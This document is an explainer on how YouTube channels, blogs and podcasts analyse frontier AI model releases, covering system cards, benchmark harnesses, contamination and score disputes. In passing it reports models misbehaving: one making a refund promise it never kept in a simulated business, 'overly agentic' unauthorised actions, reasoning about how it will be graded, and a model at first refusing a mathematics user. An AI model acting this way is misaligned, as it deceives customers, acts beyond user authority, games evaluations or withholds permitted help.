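# How AI Explained and similar channels analyse frontier AI model releases

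## The channels and the documents they analyse

Release analysis is commentary on a new frontier model's documents, scores and behaviour, published soon after the model's launch. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models available at a given time. Most analysts work independently as YouTube presenters, podcasters, bloggers or newsletter writers. They read what the developer has published, look for details missing from the headline, often try the model themselves, and tell a general audience what has changed. The best-known example is AI Explained, a YouTube channel whose British presenter goes by his first name, Philip.

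*Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, ranks several hundred models by a combined measure of capability. Soon after 3 September 2026, its top ten had all been released since 5 March, six by OpenAI and four by Anthropic, on eight separate dates. Anyone trying to keep up with those two companies had a new launch to analyse every three or four weeks, not counting launches from Google, Meta or the Chinese laboratories. The documents for a single launch can run past 300 pages.

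### What arrives with a new model

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 had most of the usual parts. The most visible was the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a long web page that opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Demonstrations and praise from customers follow, and the page ends with tables comparing Astra's scores with those of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tables are more informative than the slogan, and a good part of a release analyst's job is reading far enough to find the rows where a rival leads. Many of the cells for rival models are blank, but in two of the rows that have figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model is well ahead. It scores 65.7 to Astra's 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number, and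 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

A technical report is a developer's account of what a model can do and, sometimes, how the developer built it. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a detailed paper on its R1 model in January 2025, the *AI Explained Official Podcast* gave about ten minutes of its 24 January episode to R1 and its training method. Developers often disclose less. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI credited work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and gave little more detail.

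A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. Anthropic's system cards have grown quickly. AI Explained's May 2025 episode *Claude 4* covers a 120-page card. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, had 212 pages, according to Philip in *AI Explained Official Podcast*. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and its sibling model Mythos 5 shared a card of 319 pages.

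Facts that matter to users can be hard to find in a document of that size. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 came out, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Jonathon Ready had spotted one in the card. Anthropic had limited how well the model would help with requests about building frontier language models, and it did not tell users when the limit applied. Few people who read only the announcement would have known about this. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to a *Wired* story that Willison cited.

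System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day and revised it on 9 September, adding, among other things, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. AI Explained published its video on Astra on 4 September, so it could only draw on the earlier text.

Some launches also come with a separate risk report. With Claude 4, Anthropic published a 25-page report on why it had activated ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels", which requires stricter protections against misuse and theft. With Claude Mythos in April 2026, it published an update on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI Explained's *Claude Mythos* links to that update and to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations, but not the general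 public, access to Mythos.

Analysts get access to a model after its documents, and sometimes not at all. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days". The version subscribers get also differs slightly from the one in the published results. OpenAI ran Astra's main hacking tests with its production safeguards switched off, whereas the public version refuses tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept attack. Analysts who try the product can therefore check only some of the published claims and have to rely on the documents for the rest.

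### The terms in a score table

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In SRE-Bench, for example, a model has to work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. With a single attempt at each task, Astra solved 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%.

A harness is the software and settings through which a tester runs a model on a benchmark, and it can greatly affect the score. The non-profit ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum effort setting, scored 62.7% through the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.6% through a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's own table lists 99.9%,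 the best figure from the second harness, and gives the setup in a footnote. Both harnesses give valid results, since the standard one tests every developer's model on the same footing and the other is closer to the way customers would run Astra.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI worried about contamination in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on a new version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The new version may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop, but a viewer who heard only "100%" would be misled.

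A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that small differences between their scores mean almost nothing. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is saturated, since all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%.

A human baseline is the average score of a sample of people on the same benchmark. SimpleBench, Philip's test of everyday reasoning, has a baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Baselines vary widely in reliability. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the players who finished each level. A headline that a model is "better than humans" can refer to either kind of baseline, and it is rarely clear which.

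### AI Explained and its outlets

Philip has said little publicly about himself. His September 2024 essay for Freethink, *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*, ends with a short biography that covers only his projects, with no mention of a degree or employer. His author page at Big Think, where he appears as "Philip L", has the same text. In the essay he says that he once squared 1,879,602 in his head because he was very bored, and that it took him an hour.

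The work goes back at least to 2023, the year of SmartGPT, a system in which a model reflected on several candidate answers to the same question. Philip recalled in *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*, a Signal to Noise newsletter post of 7 November 2025, that he had been comparing language models even before SmartGPT. In his episode notes for 10 November 2024, he pointed out that a paper on the flaws of MMLU, then a standard test of general knowledge, cited him.

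The channel also has a newsletter, Signal to Noise, which was running by April 2024, with some posts reserved for paying readers. It comes out irregularly, with twelve archived posts between May 2024 and December 2025 and none from June to October 2025. Items usually have the headings "What Happened?", "So What?" and "Does It Change Everything?", and Philip answers the last with the face of a die. He gave a four to Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

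AI Insiders, a paid membership on the subscription site Patreon, existed by September 2024. The podcast began on 28 October 2024 with an episode on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its episodes have the same titles as the YouTube videos, and its host's site listed 61 episodes in July 2026. SimpleBench came out within days of the first episode. LM Council, a free app that lets a user put one question to several models in a group chat, followed on 7 November 2025. Philip, its sole developer, called it his first app. The app also has a page of benchmark scores, almost all from independent checks by Epoch AI and the data company Scale AI, though the SimpleBench results are his own.

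Philip's own audience figures concern the membership. According to the Freethink biography, AI Insiders had more than 1,000 professionals in 30 industries in September 2024. In November 2025 he described the associated Discord chat group as having "hundreds" of members, then corrected that to "now 1000+". The Freethink figure probably counts paying members and the Discord figure people in the chat, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

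The available figures for AI Explained's YouTube audience come from outside trackers. SocialPruf, a social media statistics site, listed 423,000 subscribers in May 2026. Summify, a video-summary service, listed 458,000 at some point after 10 November 2026, about 8% more in half a year. Over the twelve months to May, SocialPruf counted 33 videos and 3.11 million views, or roughly 94,000 views per video. The most-watched video, with 200,000 views, was about Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates playable worlds. A video about a long document, "Claude Mythos: Highlights from 244-page Release", had 149,000 views after about a month, also well above the channel's average.

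Model releases are only part of the output. Of the eight videos Summify lists from 27 August to 10 November 2026, four name a new model in the title, and most of the rest concern the laboratories' own warnings about control and pace. Single videos also mix releases with other subjects. About half of the 22-minute video on GPT-5.4 from March 2026 covered the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of AI.

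### Others doing similar work

Zvi Mowshowitz does the same job in text, at far greater length. In the summer of 2026 he covered Claude Opus 5 in three separate posts, one on the system card, one on model welfare (whether the model has interests that deserve moral consideration) and one on capabilities, in addition to his regular round-up. He wrote in *AI #179 Part 1* that he had started moving posts to weekends when speed mattered most. He usually quotes an evaluator or a developer at length and then argues his own view. When the testing company Andon Labs criticised Opus 5 for ignoring customers' refund requests in a simulated vending business, he answered that this was fine if the model was reasoning that it was in a simulation, and bad if it was making excuses. He also follows up on earlier results. In the same post he reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's poor first score on ARC-AGI-3 had come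 from a harness that failed to retain the model's memory, and that the score tripled after a fix.

The podcast *Last Week in AI*, hosted by Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris (2026), is closer to a summary of the week's AI news. Its 253rd episode, recorded on 29 July 2026, covered 21 items in a little over an hour and a half. Opus 5, which had just come out, got about five minutes, under a headline from *The Verge*. Two months earlier, AI Explained's *New Claude* spent more than twenty minutes on Claude Opus 4.8, including about four on benchmarks, three on misalignment and one on model welfare. The video drew on a 244-page card and private testing, and examined whether the developer's claims for the model held up against the developer's own documents.

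In 2025 AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice with an emphasis on large global risks, built a film around a single document. This was *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about how AI development might go. Like videos that analyse model releases, the film explains a long text to people who will not read it. But because the text is a forecast, there are no scores to check or product to try, and the film did not have to come out the next day.

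Tutorials start from the product. Lenny's Newsletter covered the Astra launch with a hands-on episode in which the presenter had the model work on a customer database, made thumbnails and 3D graphics, built a Mac app, and finally discussed whether Astra was worth using every day. This may be the most useful coverage for someone deciding whether to subscribe. However, it is based on one person's experience with their own tasks, and viewers would not expect it to explain how the model behaved in safety tests or which harness OpenAI used to get its 99.9%.

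## Reading a release on the day it appears

AI Explained often publishes its analysis within a day of a launch. Its GPT-5 episode came out on the day of the model's release, 7 August 2025. Philip wrote that he had read OpenAI's o3-mini paper in full two hours after its release. He follows much the same routine each time. He collects and reads the documents, compares the new model with earlier ones, tries it, decides which findings are worth covering and lists his sources under the episode. An online archive, mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Explained Official Podcast*, has the dates, chapters and links of most episodes from October 2024 to February 2026, which makes the routine fairly easy to reconstruct.

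### Reading, comparing and trying

Claude 4 came out on 22 May 2025, and Philip published a 19-minute episode the same day. He had early access, which gave him a head start on testing but also a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. He says he read the 120-page system card and the 25-page ASL-3 report and watched the two-hour launch video. The reading alone would take almost five hours at two minutes a page.

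In April 2026, AI Explained presented more than 30 highlights from the 244-page card for Claude Mythos, which Philip had read "in full, old-school, no AI summary". At about two minutes a page, that would take eight hours. The 319 pages on Fable 5 took him "all day". Viewers can't confirm that he reads every page, but they can check his highlights against the card, which matters more.

Longer cards also force AI Explained to leave out far more than before. The channel took 20 highlights from the Claude 4 card, or one for every six pages, but only 15 from the 244-page Claude Opus 4.8 card in May 2026, or about one for every 16. The ratio for Fable 5 was similar.

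Willison (2026), in *2,027 posts tagged “llms”*, wrote that he goes straight to the "what's new" pages for developers rather than the announcement, because they have more information he can act on. For Claude Sonnet 5 he then turned to the system card. It showed that the model was much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, which helped to explain why the US government had not blocked the release. It makes sense to begin a system card with the table of contents, since Anthropic keeps adding sections. The Mythos card, for example, has a new, largely qualitative section on users' experiences with the model, which anyone who read only the familiar sections would have missed.

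Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal changes that the developer does not discuss. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz noticed a chart in that model's card showing that the score for not helping with biological weapons in longer test conversations had fallen from 96% to 88%. Anthropic did not discuss the drop in the rest of that section. Philip looks for such changes too, and his episode on GPT-5.1 has a chapter called "Some Regressions".

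When analysts try the model themselves, they learn most by giving every model the same task. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he chose partly because he thought no laboratory would train for it. Anyone can judge the picture at a glance, though he concedes that "pelicans aren't everything". Philip uses a more elaborate task. According to a July 2026 transcript in StationLM's *This Was Not a Normal Set of Model Release* (2026), he gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same prompt he had given Fable 5, for a game in the style of Pokémon. Sol finished within 20 minutes on its fast setting, while Fable had taken more than an hour. Sol's game had a better title page but was less striking overall, and it got the sound settings wrong twice. He published the game so that viewers could play it and see what he was judging, but one prompt is thin evidence about two models.

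The last step is adding the list of links. For Gemini 3 in November 2025, technical problems led Philip to publish without links or chapters, so viewers had to find the documents themselves.

### Two models in 26 minutes

On 6 February 2026 Philip of AI Explained published *The Two Best AI Models/Enemies Just Got Released Simultaneously*, about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's coding model. He put the gap between the launches at 26 minutes, while a news show from Mastra (2026) put it at 15. He counted about 250 pages of reports, 212 of them in Anthropic's system card.

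The episode lasts just under 20 minutes. Its order differs from that of the card, in which Anthropic (2026) covers capabilities first and then the safety tests. Philip opens with "Self-improvement?", which takes less than two minutes, and moves on to "Knowledge Work". He spends almost four minutes on "Overly agentic behaviour", meaning actions the user has not authorised. He then covers "Who Shouldn't Use Claude Opus" and "Step-change?". The last chapter, on Claude's "Personhood", is the longest, at more than four and a half minutes.

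His comments in each part can be pieced together from Summify's page of the same title, though that page is machine-written. The chapter on self-improvement shows what a full reading can find. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and at first the answer seemed to be no. Later in the card, we learn that some respondents thought the model could manage this within three months with enough supporting software, and a few thought it already could. The answers apparently depended on how people had understood the question, and on Anthropic contacting some of them directly. A reader who stopped at the first passage would have come away with a much firmer "no" than the evidence supported. Mowshowitz, working separately, also singled out the survey, because Anthropic had relied on it after its tests could no longer rule out a higher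 risk level.

Fifteen links to sources appear below the chapter list. Four go to the developers' launch posts and system cards, four to the publishers of benchmarks, six to posts on X, and one to Philip's Patreon. A viewer who doubted the survey result could therefore check it in the system card. The link for a simulated vending-machine business that Opus 4.6 ran goes to the testers' own report. Other claims are harder to check. The link for an apology from Anthropic leads to an image on X without the rest of the document, and the link for a claim about AI's share of the code on GitHub leads to someone's post. The links to the system cards don't include page numbers, so checking a single sentence can mean searching all 212 pages.

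No chapter title mentions GPT-5.3 Codex. This may partly reflect Philip's interests, but OpenAI also published less, and its documents can't have come to much more than 40 pages. An analyst who works from what developers publish will find more to say about the developer that publishes more, and much of it will be unflattering. Mowshowitz acknowledged this in his own review, writing that he criticised Anthropic a lot more than he would have if it had run fewer tests or shared less, and that its card was "miles better" than those of its competitors. The company with the longest list of problems therefore doesn't necessarily have the most dangerous model.

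### The same release in writing

Mowshowitz began publishing on Monday 9 February, three days after Philip's episode. He planned one post a day, starting with everyday safety and model welfare, then more serious risks, capabilities, his weekly round-up, and finally GPT-5.3 Codex on Friday. In Wednesday's capabilities post, *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, he said he was only then about to start on OpenAI's system card. Someone who read only him would have waited a week to learn about Codex.

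They would have learned a good deal more by waiting. In his posts on the card, he quotes Anthropic's findings and answers them one by one, so readers can see the original wording and decide whether they disagree with him, which is hard to do with a video. He also covers subjects missing from both Philip's chapter titles and the machine summary, such as the number of days outside testers had with the model, which he thought was far too few.

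The capabilities post relies mostly on other people's work. By Wednesday, outside groups had published results on a dozen or more benchmarks, including Philip's SimpleBench, where Opus 4.6 came second. Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, had also reported that he ran each task twice instead of the usual five times because the model was so expensive, which made the error bars wider. An analyst working on launch day has to depend mostly on the developer's figures.

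Mowshowitz then collects users' reactions and sorts them into positive, negative and ambiguous. He says his rule is to print everything he receives until there is a critical mass, and then try to be representative. This guards against picking only the replies that suit him, but the people who reply to a blogger on X, many of whom are AI researchers or programmers, aren't typical of users.

Both men choose what to cover, but Mowshowitz is more explicit about how he does it. "Anything not mentioned wasn't scary," he wrote of his cuts to the Opus 4.6 card. By the time of *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he was concentrating on what had changed since earlier cards, and that one post still ran to about 4,500 words. In its opening, which an aggregator reproduced, he warned that it assumed some familiarity with system cards. Newcomers are better off with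 the video. The posts suit people who want to argue with the analysis or find out what a card contains on a particular subject.

### What speed costs and what waiting gains

Early coverage can repeat figures that are later revised. In his July episode on GPT-5.6 Sol, Philip told viewers that the model had scored 8% on ARC-AGI-3, against less than 2% for its rivals. Mowshowitz reported that this score tripled once the harness was fixed. Philip had repeated the published figure correctly, but anyone who watched only that episode would greatly underestimate the model's score.

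Release documents can also change after launch. OpenAI later revised both the terminology and the substance of the GPT-6 Astra system card's section on "metagaming", meaning that a model reasons about how it will be graded. Launch-day descriptions of that section therefore refer to text that OpenAI has since replaced.

First impressions of a model's importance are also unreliable. In February, Philip predicted that people would be discussing Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex for at least the next two months. Two weeks later he asked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was the new best model, and two weeks after that he covered GPT-5.4.

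Waiting gives a reviewer time to reconsider. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, published in April 2026, Mowshowitz left model welfare out of his review of the 232-page card because he thought something had gone seriously wrong there and wanted to investigate it in a separate post. He promised that post for the next day but published the capabilities review first, as *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, explaining that he was having good conversations about the welfare post and that it "needs another day to cook". The one-day delay did his readers very little harm.

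Users also need time to gain experience with a model, and the product can change in the meantime. When Mowshowitz gathered reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, one mathematics user said it had flatly refused to do what he asked at first but became good after an update. A launch-day review could have recorded only the initial refusal.

But a late analysis may be out of date when it appears. In autumn 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz admitted that this "largely invalidates" his analysis of Argon's model and safety cards. Weekly shows have a similar problem. Last Week in AI (2026) recorded its episode on Fable 5 on 12 June and released it on 17 June, with a note that the hosts had recorded just before the "OTHER big news" about the model.

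A quick first report followed by a slower one would avoid most of these problems. Philip does something close to this when he returns to a model in later episodes, but only viewers who keep watching benefit.

### Mistakes and corrections

Most of the mistakes that can be documented in AI Explained's notes are in the links. In the notes for 5 December 2025, a link labelled "OpenAI Code Red" goes to an Anthropic page about AI safety. In the notes from two weeks later, the link to a study by the evaluation group METR is two addresses run together, and the link for Google's video generator Veo 3.1 opens a page about a different system. On the official page for the Opus 4.8 episode, the link labelled "GDPVal", a test of professional work, goes to a hallucination benchmark, although the correct paper is the next link down.

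These slips are small and presumably come from working fast, but viewers need the links to check the rest. The episode notes from October 2024 to April 2026 contain no correction notices. Philip may correct himself in later videos or in comments, and he did correct a membership figure in his newsletter, but someone who finds an old episode through a search would not see these corrections. At the end of the July episode he asked viewers to tell him what he had "inevitably missed", which is a good habit, though it would be more useful if he added their answers to the notes.

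Mowshowitz tends to correct the record in his next post, as in his report on the repaired ARC-AGI-3 score and his remark about Argon. This helps regular readers but not people who reach the older post from elsewhere. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card is a better approach. It appears at the top of the document and gives a date and description for each change. A video description or blog post could easily include one too.

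### AI summaries as a reading aid

Philip says he does not let a model read the cards for him, even when they are 200 or 300 pages long. In July he told viewers that he had read everything he could "manually". The pages that other companies generate automatically from his videos suggest that he is right to be careful.

StationLM puts a machine-written summary above its transcript of the July episode. The summary gives the presenter's name as Philip Isola, although his own author page has him as "Philip L". It also lists "Frontier Labs" as a company, when Philip was using the phrase for OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The most serious error could lead readers to distrust the wrong benchmark. Philip questioned Meta's high score on Humanity's Last Exam because Scale AI helped to create that test and, as he put it, Meta had bought Scale. The summary instead lists Scale AI as a creator of Agents' Last Exam,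 a different test that Philip recommended because it was new and less likely to be contaminated.

The transcript also has errors, such as "flawed series" for Anthropic's "Claude series". That one is easy to spot, but the errors in the summary are harder to notice because its sentences are fluent and sound plausible.

The Summify page on the February episode has a similar problem. It gives refunds as an example of actions the model might take without human oversight, but according to the vending-machine testers, whom Mowshowitz quoted, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then never paid it, because "every dollar counts". The summary also turns Stanford into "Stamford". Two pages are too few to show how often such errors occur, and not every model would make the same ones. But all of these errors are in short accounts of videos lasting 20 minutes or less, which are much easier to condense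 than 300 pages.

Choosing what matters is probably the harder part for a machine. In autumn 2026 Mowshowitz relayed the writer Sarah Constantin's assessment that AI agents were highly reliable at web search but unreliable at literature reviews, mainly because they picked the wrong papers. An analyst who takes 15 points from 244 pages makes the same kind of selection. Mowshowitz also noted that most of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card was Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision, so asking Claude to summarise it adds another layer of self-evaluation.

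AI can still help with the parts of the job that a person can check. Mowshowitz tells readers who are confused by his Fable 5.1 post to ask a model about it. An analyst could ask a model where a card discusses a particular test and then read those pages. This saves searching, and the analyst will notice at once if the model gives the wrong page.

It is safer for presenters to disclose their methods, whatever they are. Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m mortified’* (August 2026) that Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known presenters, had apologised for overusing ChatGPT in making his videos after fans accused him of leaving a prompt in by mistake.

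## Checking the developer's benchmark scores

The score table is the part of a launch most likely to reach people second-hand, and the developer makes it. The numbers in it are rarely false. But the developer chooses the rivals, the settings and the tests, and often leaves the details a reader needs to the footnotes, of which the Astra announcement has 17. Six questions cover most of what an analyst has to ask:

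1. Which rival models are in the table, and at what settings?
2. What harness ran each model?
3. How much computation did the answers take?
4. Could the model have seen the questions in training?
5. Is the gap larger than sampling error?
6. Which tests are missing?

### Rivals and settings

OpenAI gives each of its Astra scores as "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Each score can therefore be the best of several runs, and the best setting may change from row to row, so a customer who uses one setting may not match every score in the column. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came at "high", and ARC Prize measured a slightly lower score at "max".

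The rival models in a developer's comparison may have had fewer attempts at a benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the organisation ran Anthropic's model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was so short. The 30.2% that OpenAI reports for Opus 5 comes from that one setting.

The footnotes show smaller differences. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for its own two models, though it says this made little difference. The Fable figures in the same row come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards, and this probably helps Anthropic. OpenAI left Fable's cells blank on three biology and chemistry tests because Fable refuses most of the questions. Other blanks may only mean that nobody ran the test.

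### Computation

A high score can come from a better model or from many more attempts, so it helps to report how much computation was used. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5%, using 172 times the computation.

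Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before small bonuses. In the standard harness, Astra cost more with no reasoning ($49,791, scoring 35.2%) than at maximum effort ($26,098, scoring 62.7%), probably because it took more turns to make progress without reasoning.

### Contamination

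Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs that a model was trained on benchmark material. ARC Prize describes one in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 as plain grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or mentioning colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code used in ARC puzzles. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included a lot of ARC material, though not that it included the hidden test questions.

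Keeping test questions hidden protects a benchmark less than it used to. ARC Prize explains that a developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, repeating this millions of times. If the hidden puzzles are similar to the public ones, the model will have practised something very close to the test without seeing its questions. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally".

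One useful check is to compare a model's score with its score on newer questions of the same kind, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. A lower score on the newer questions can be hard to interpret. OpenAI says some of the 20 vulnerabilities in its newer version may not permit the attack at all, so a perfect score could be impossible.

### Sampling error

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI lists Astra at 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Opus 5 at 73.2%. These percentages fit a set of 41 problems, with 40, 36 and 30 correct, so the ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is a difference of four problems. If Astra solved everything Fable did and four more, and the two models were equally good, each of those four problems would be like a coin toss. Four tosses all come up the same way one time in eight, so the lead is suggestive but not decisive. The ten-problem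 lead over Opus 5 is very hard to attribute to luck.

The differences are even smaller in the coding rows. On DeepSWE, Astra scored 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Opus 5 73.7%. On the main FrontierCode set, Fable 5 scored 53.5%, Opus 5 53.4% and Astra 53.3%. An analyst can fairly call each a tie rather than name a winner.

### Missing tests

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their official reports. On 27 of them, at least one company's model family had scored above 80%. Deveci and Ataman also found that once a company's models score high on a test, the company tends to report it less often or drop it in later releases. There is an innocent reason for this, since a saturated test no longer distinguishes between models, but the habit makes it hard to follow one test across several generations.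 The companies also often report different tests from one another.

Other people's results can fill some gaps. On the day Astra came out, Willison noticed that Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 score. An analyst could have given a rough figure from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which in July had reported ARC Prize's estimate of about 20% for Fable-class models. Two weeks after the launch, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reported that Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering, although OpenAI had called it the best model for software engineering to date.

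### The harness: ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026

The question about harnesses deserves a full example, because in July 2026 it changed one model's score by a factor of three. To follow the dispute, it helps to know what an ARC-AGI-3 score is. Each game has several levels. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize compares its number of moves with that of a roughly median human player:

level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

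A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number. A cap limits the credit for beating the human, later levels count for more than early ones, and a level the model fails scores zero. The final score is the average over all the games.

The score is therefore not the share of games a model solves. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mistakenly took 7.8% to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than one game in ten. A model that finished every level using 3.6 times as many moves as the human would also score 7.8%.

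Four numbers matter in the dispute:

| Score | Model | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 hidden games | Official |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public games | Official |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public games | OpenAI's |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 55 hidden games | Official |

On 29 July, five days after Opus 5 set its record, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had read Sol's games and found two problems with the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction,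 summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's post doesn't mention Opus 5, and the two figures don't support the headline because they come from different harnesses and different games. Sol's scores in the official harness show that the public games are easier. If the new settings had helped as much on the hidden games, Sol would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. That is only a rough guess, and Opus 5 might also have scored higher with its developer's preferred settings. An earlier version of the Decoder article suggested that Opus 5 would probably do better inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

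ARC Prize kept its harness plain because it wants to know how a model copes with something new without help, and a harness can contain a lot of human ingenuity. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness whose builders had worked from three of the public games. On a variant of a game they hadn't seen, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game it scored 0.0% both times. Scores that vary this much are weak evidence of the model's general ability.

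OpenAI's settings were different because they weren't designed for these games. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, considers custom harnesses off limits but general settings fair if they are open to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates a "potential parity issue", but he could accept this as long as testers state the settings and the cost.

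The 7.8% score understated what a customer could get from Sol, but the 38.3% score didn't justify ranking it above Opus 5. At the end of July, a careful analyst could have said that Opus 5 led by a wide margin when both models were tested under identical conditions, that OpenAI's usual settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the easier games, and that nobody had published a comparison with each model in its best setup.

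Reports also got the human scores wrong. Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI used ARC Prize's logs to estimate an average of 48% on the public games. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished those games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers beat each one.

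### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the four frontier models that ARC Prize tested scored 0.50%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In July, Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and on 3 September Astra scored 99.9%. The benchmark had lasted a little over five months, whereas the first ARC-AGI lasted from 2019 to 2024. In July, Alberto had extended the trend line and predicted saturation by the end of the year, which was too cautious.

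OpenAI's launch table makes the last step look bigger than it was. It puts Astra's 99.9% beside the official 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, although OpenAI had argued five weeks earlier that the settings behind the 7.8% held Sol back. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, still about twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's.

The test can still measure some progress, because scores with the standard harness can rise above 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them. It calls Astra's result a step change but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

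### Errors in the questions: MMLU

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In August 2023 AI Explained showed this for MMLU, then the score that developers quoted most. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Philip was testing SmartGPT with GPT-4 and reported 89.0%, against OpenAI's own 86.4%. When he checked the answers marked wrong, he found that some questions had the wrong answer in the key and others lacked text needed to answer them.

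Later work supported him. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contained an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. They counted wrong answer keys, unclear questions, and questions with no correct option or more than one as errors.

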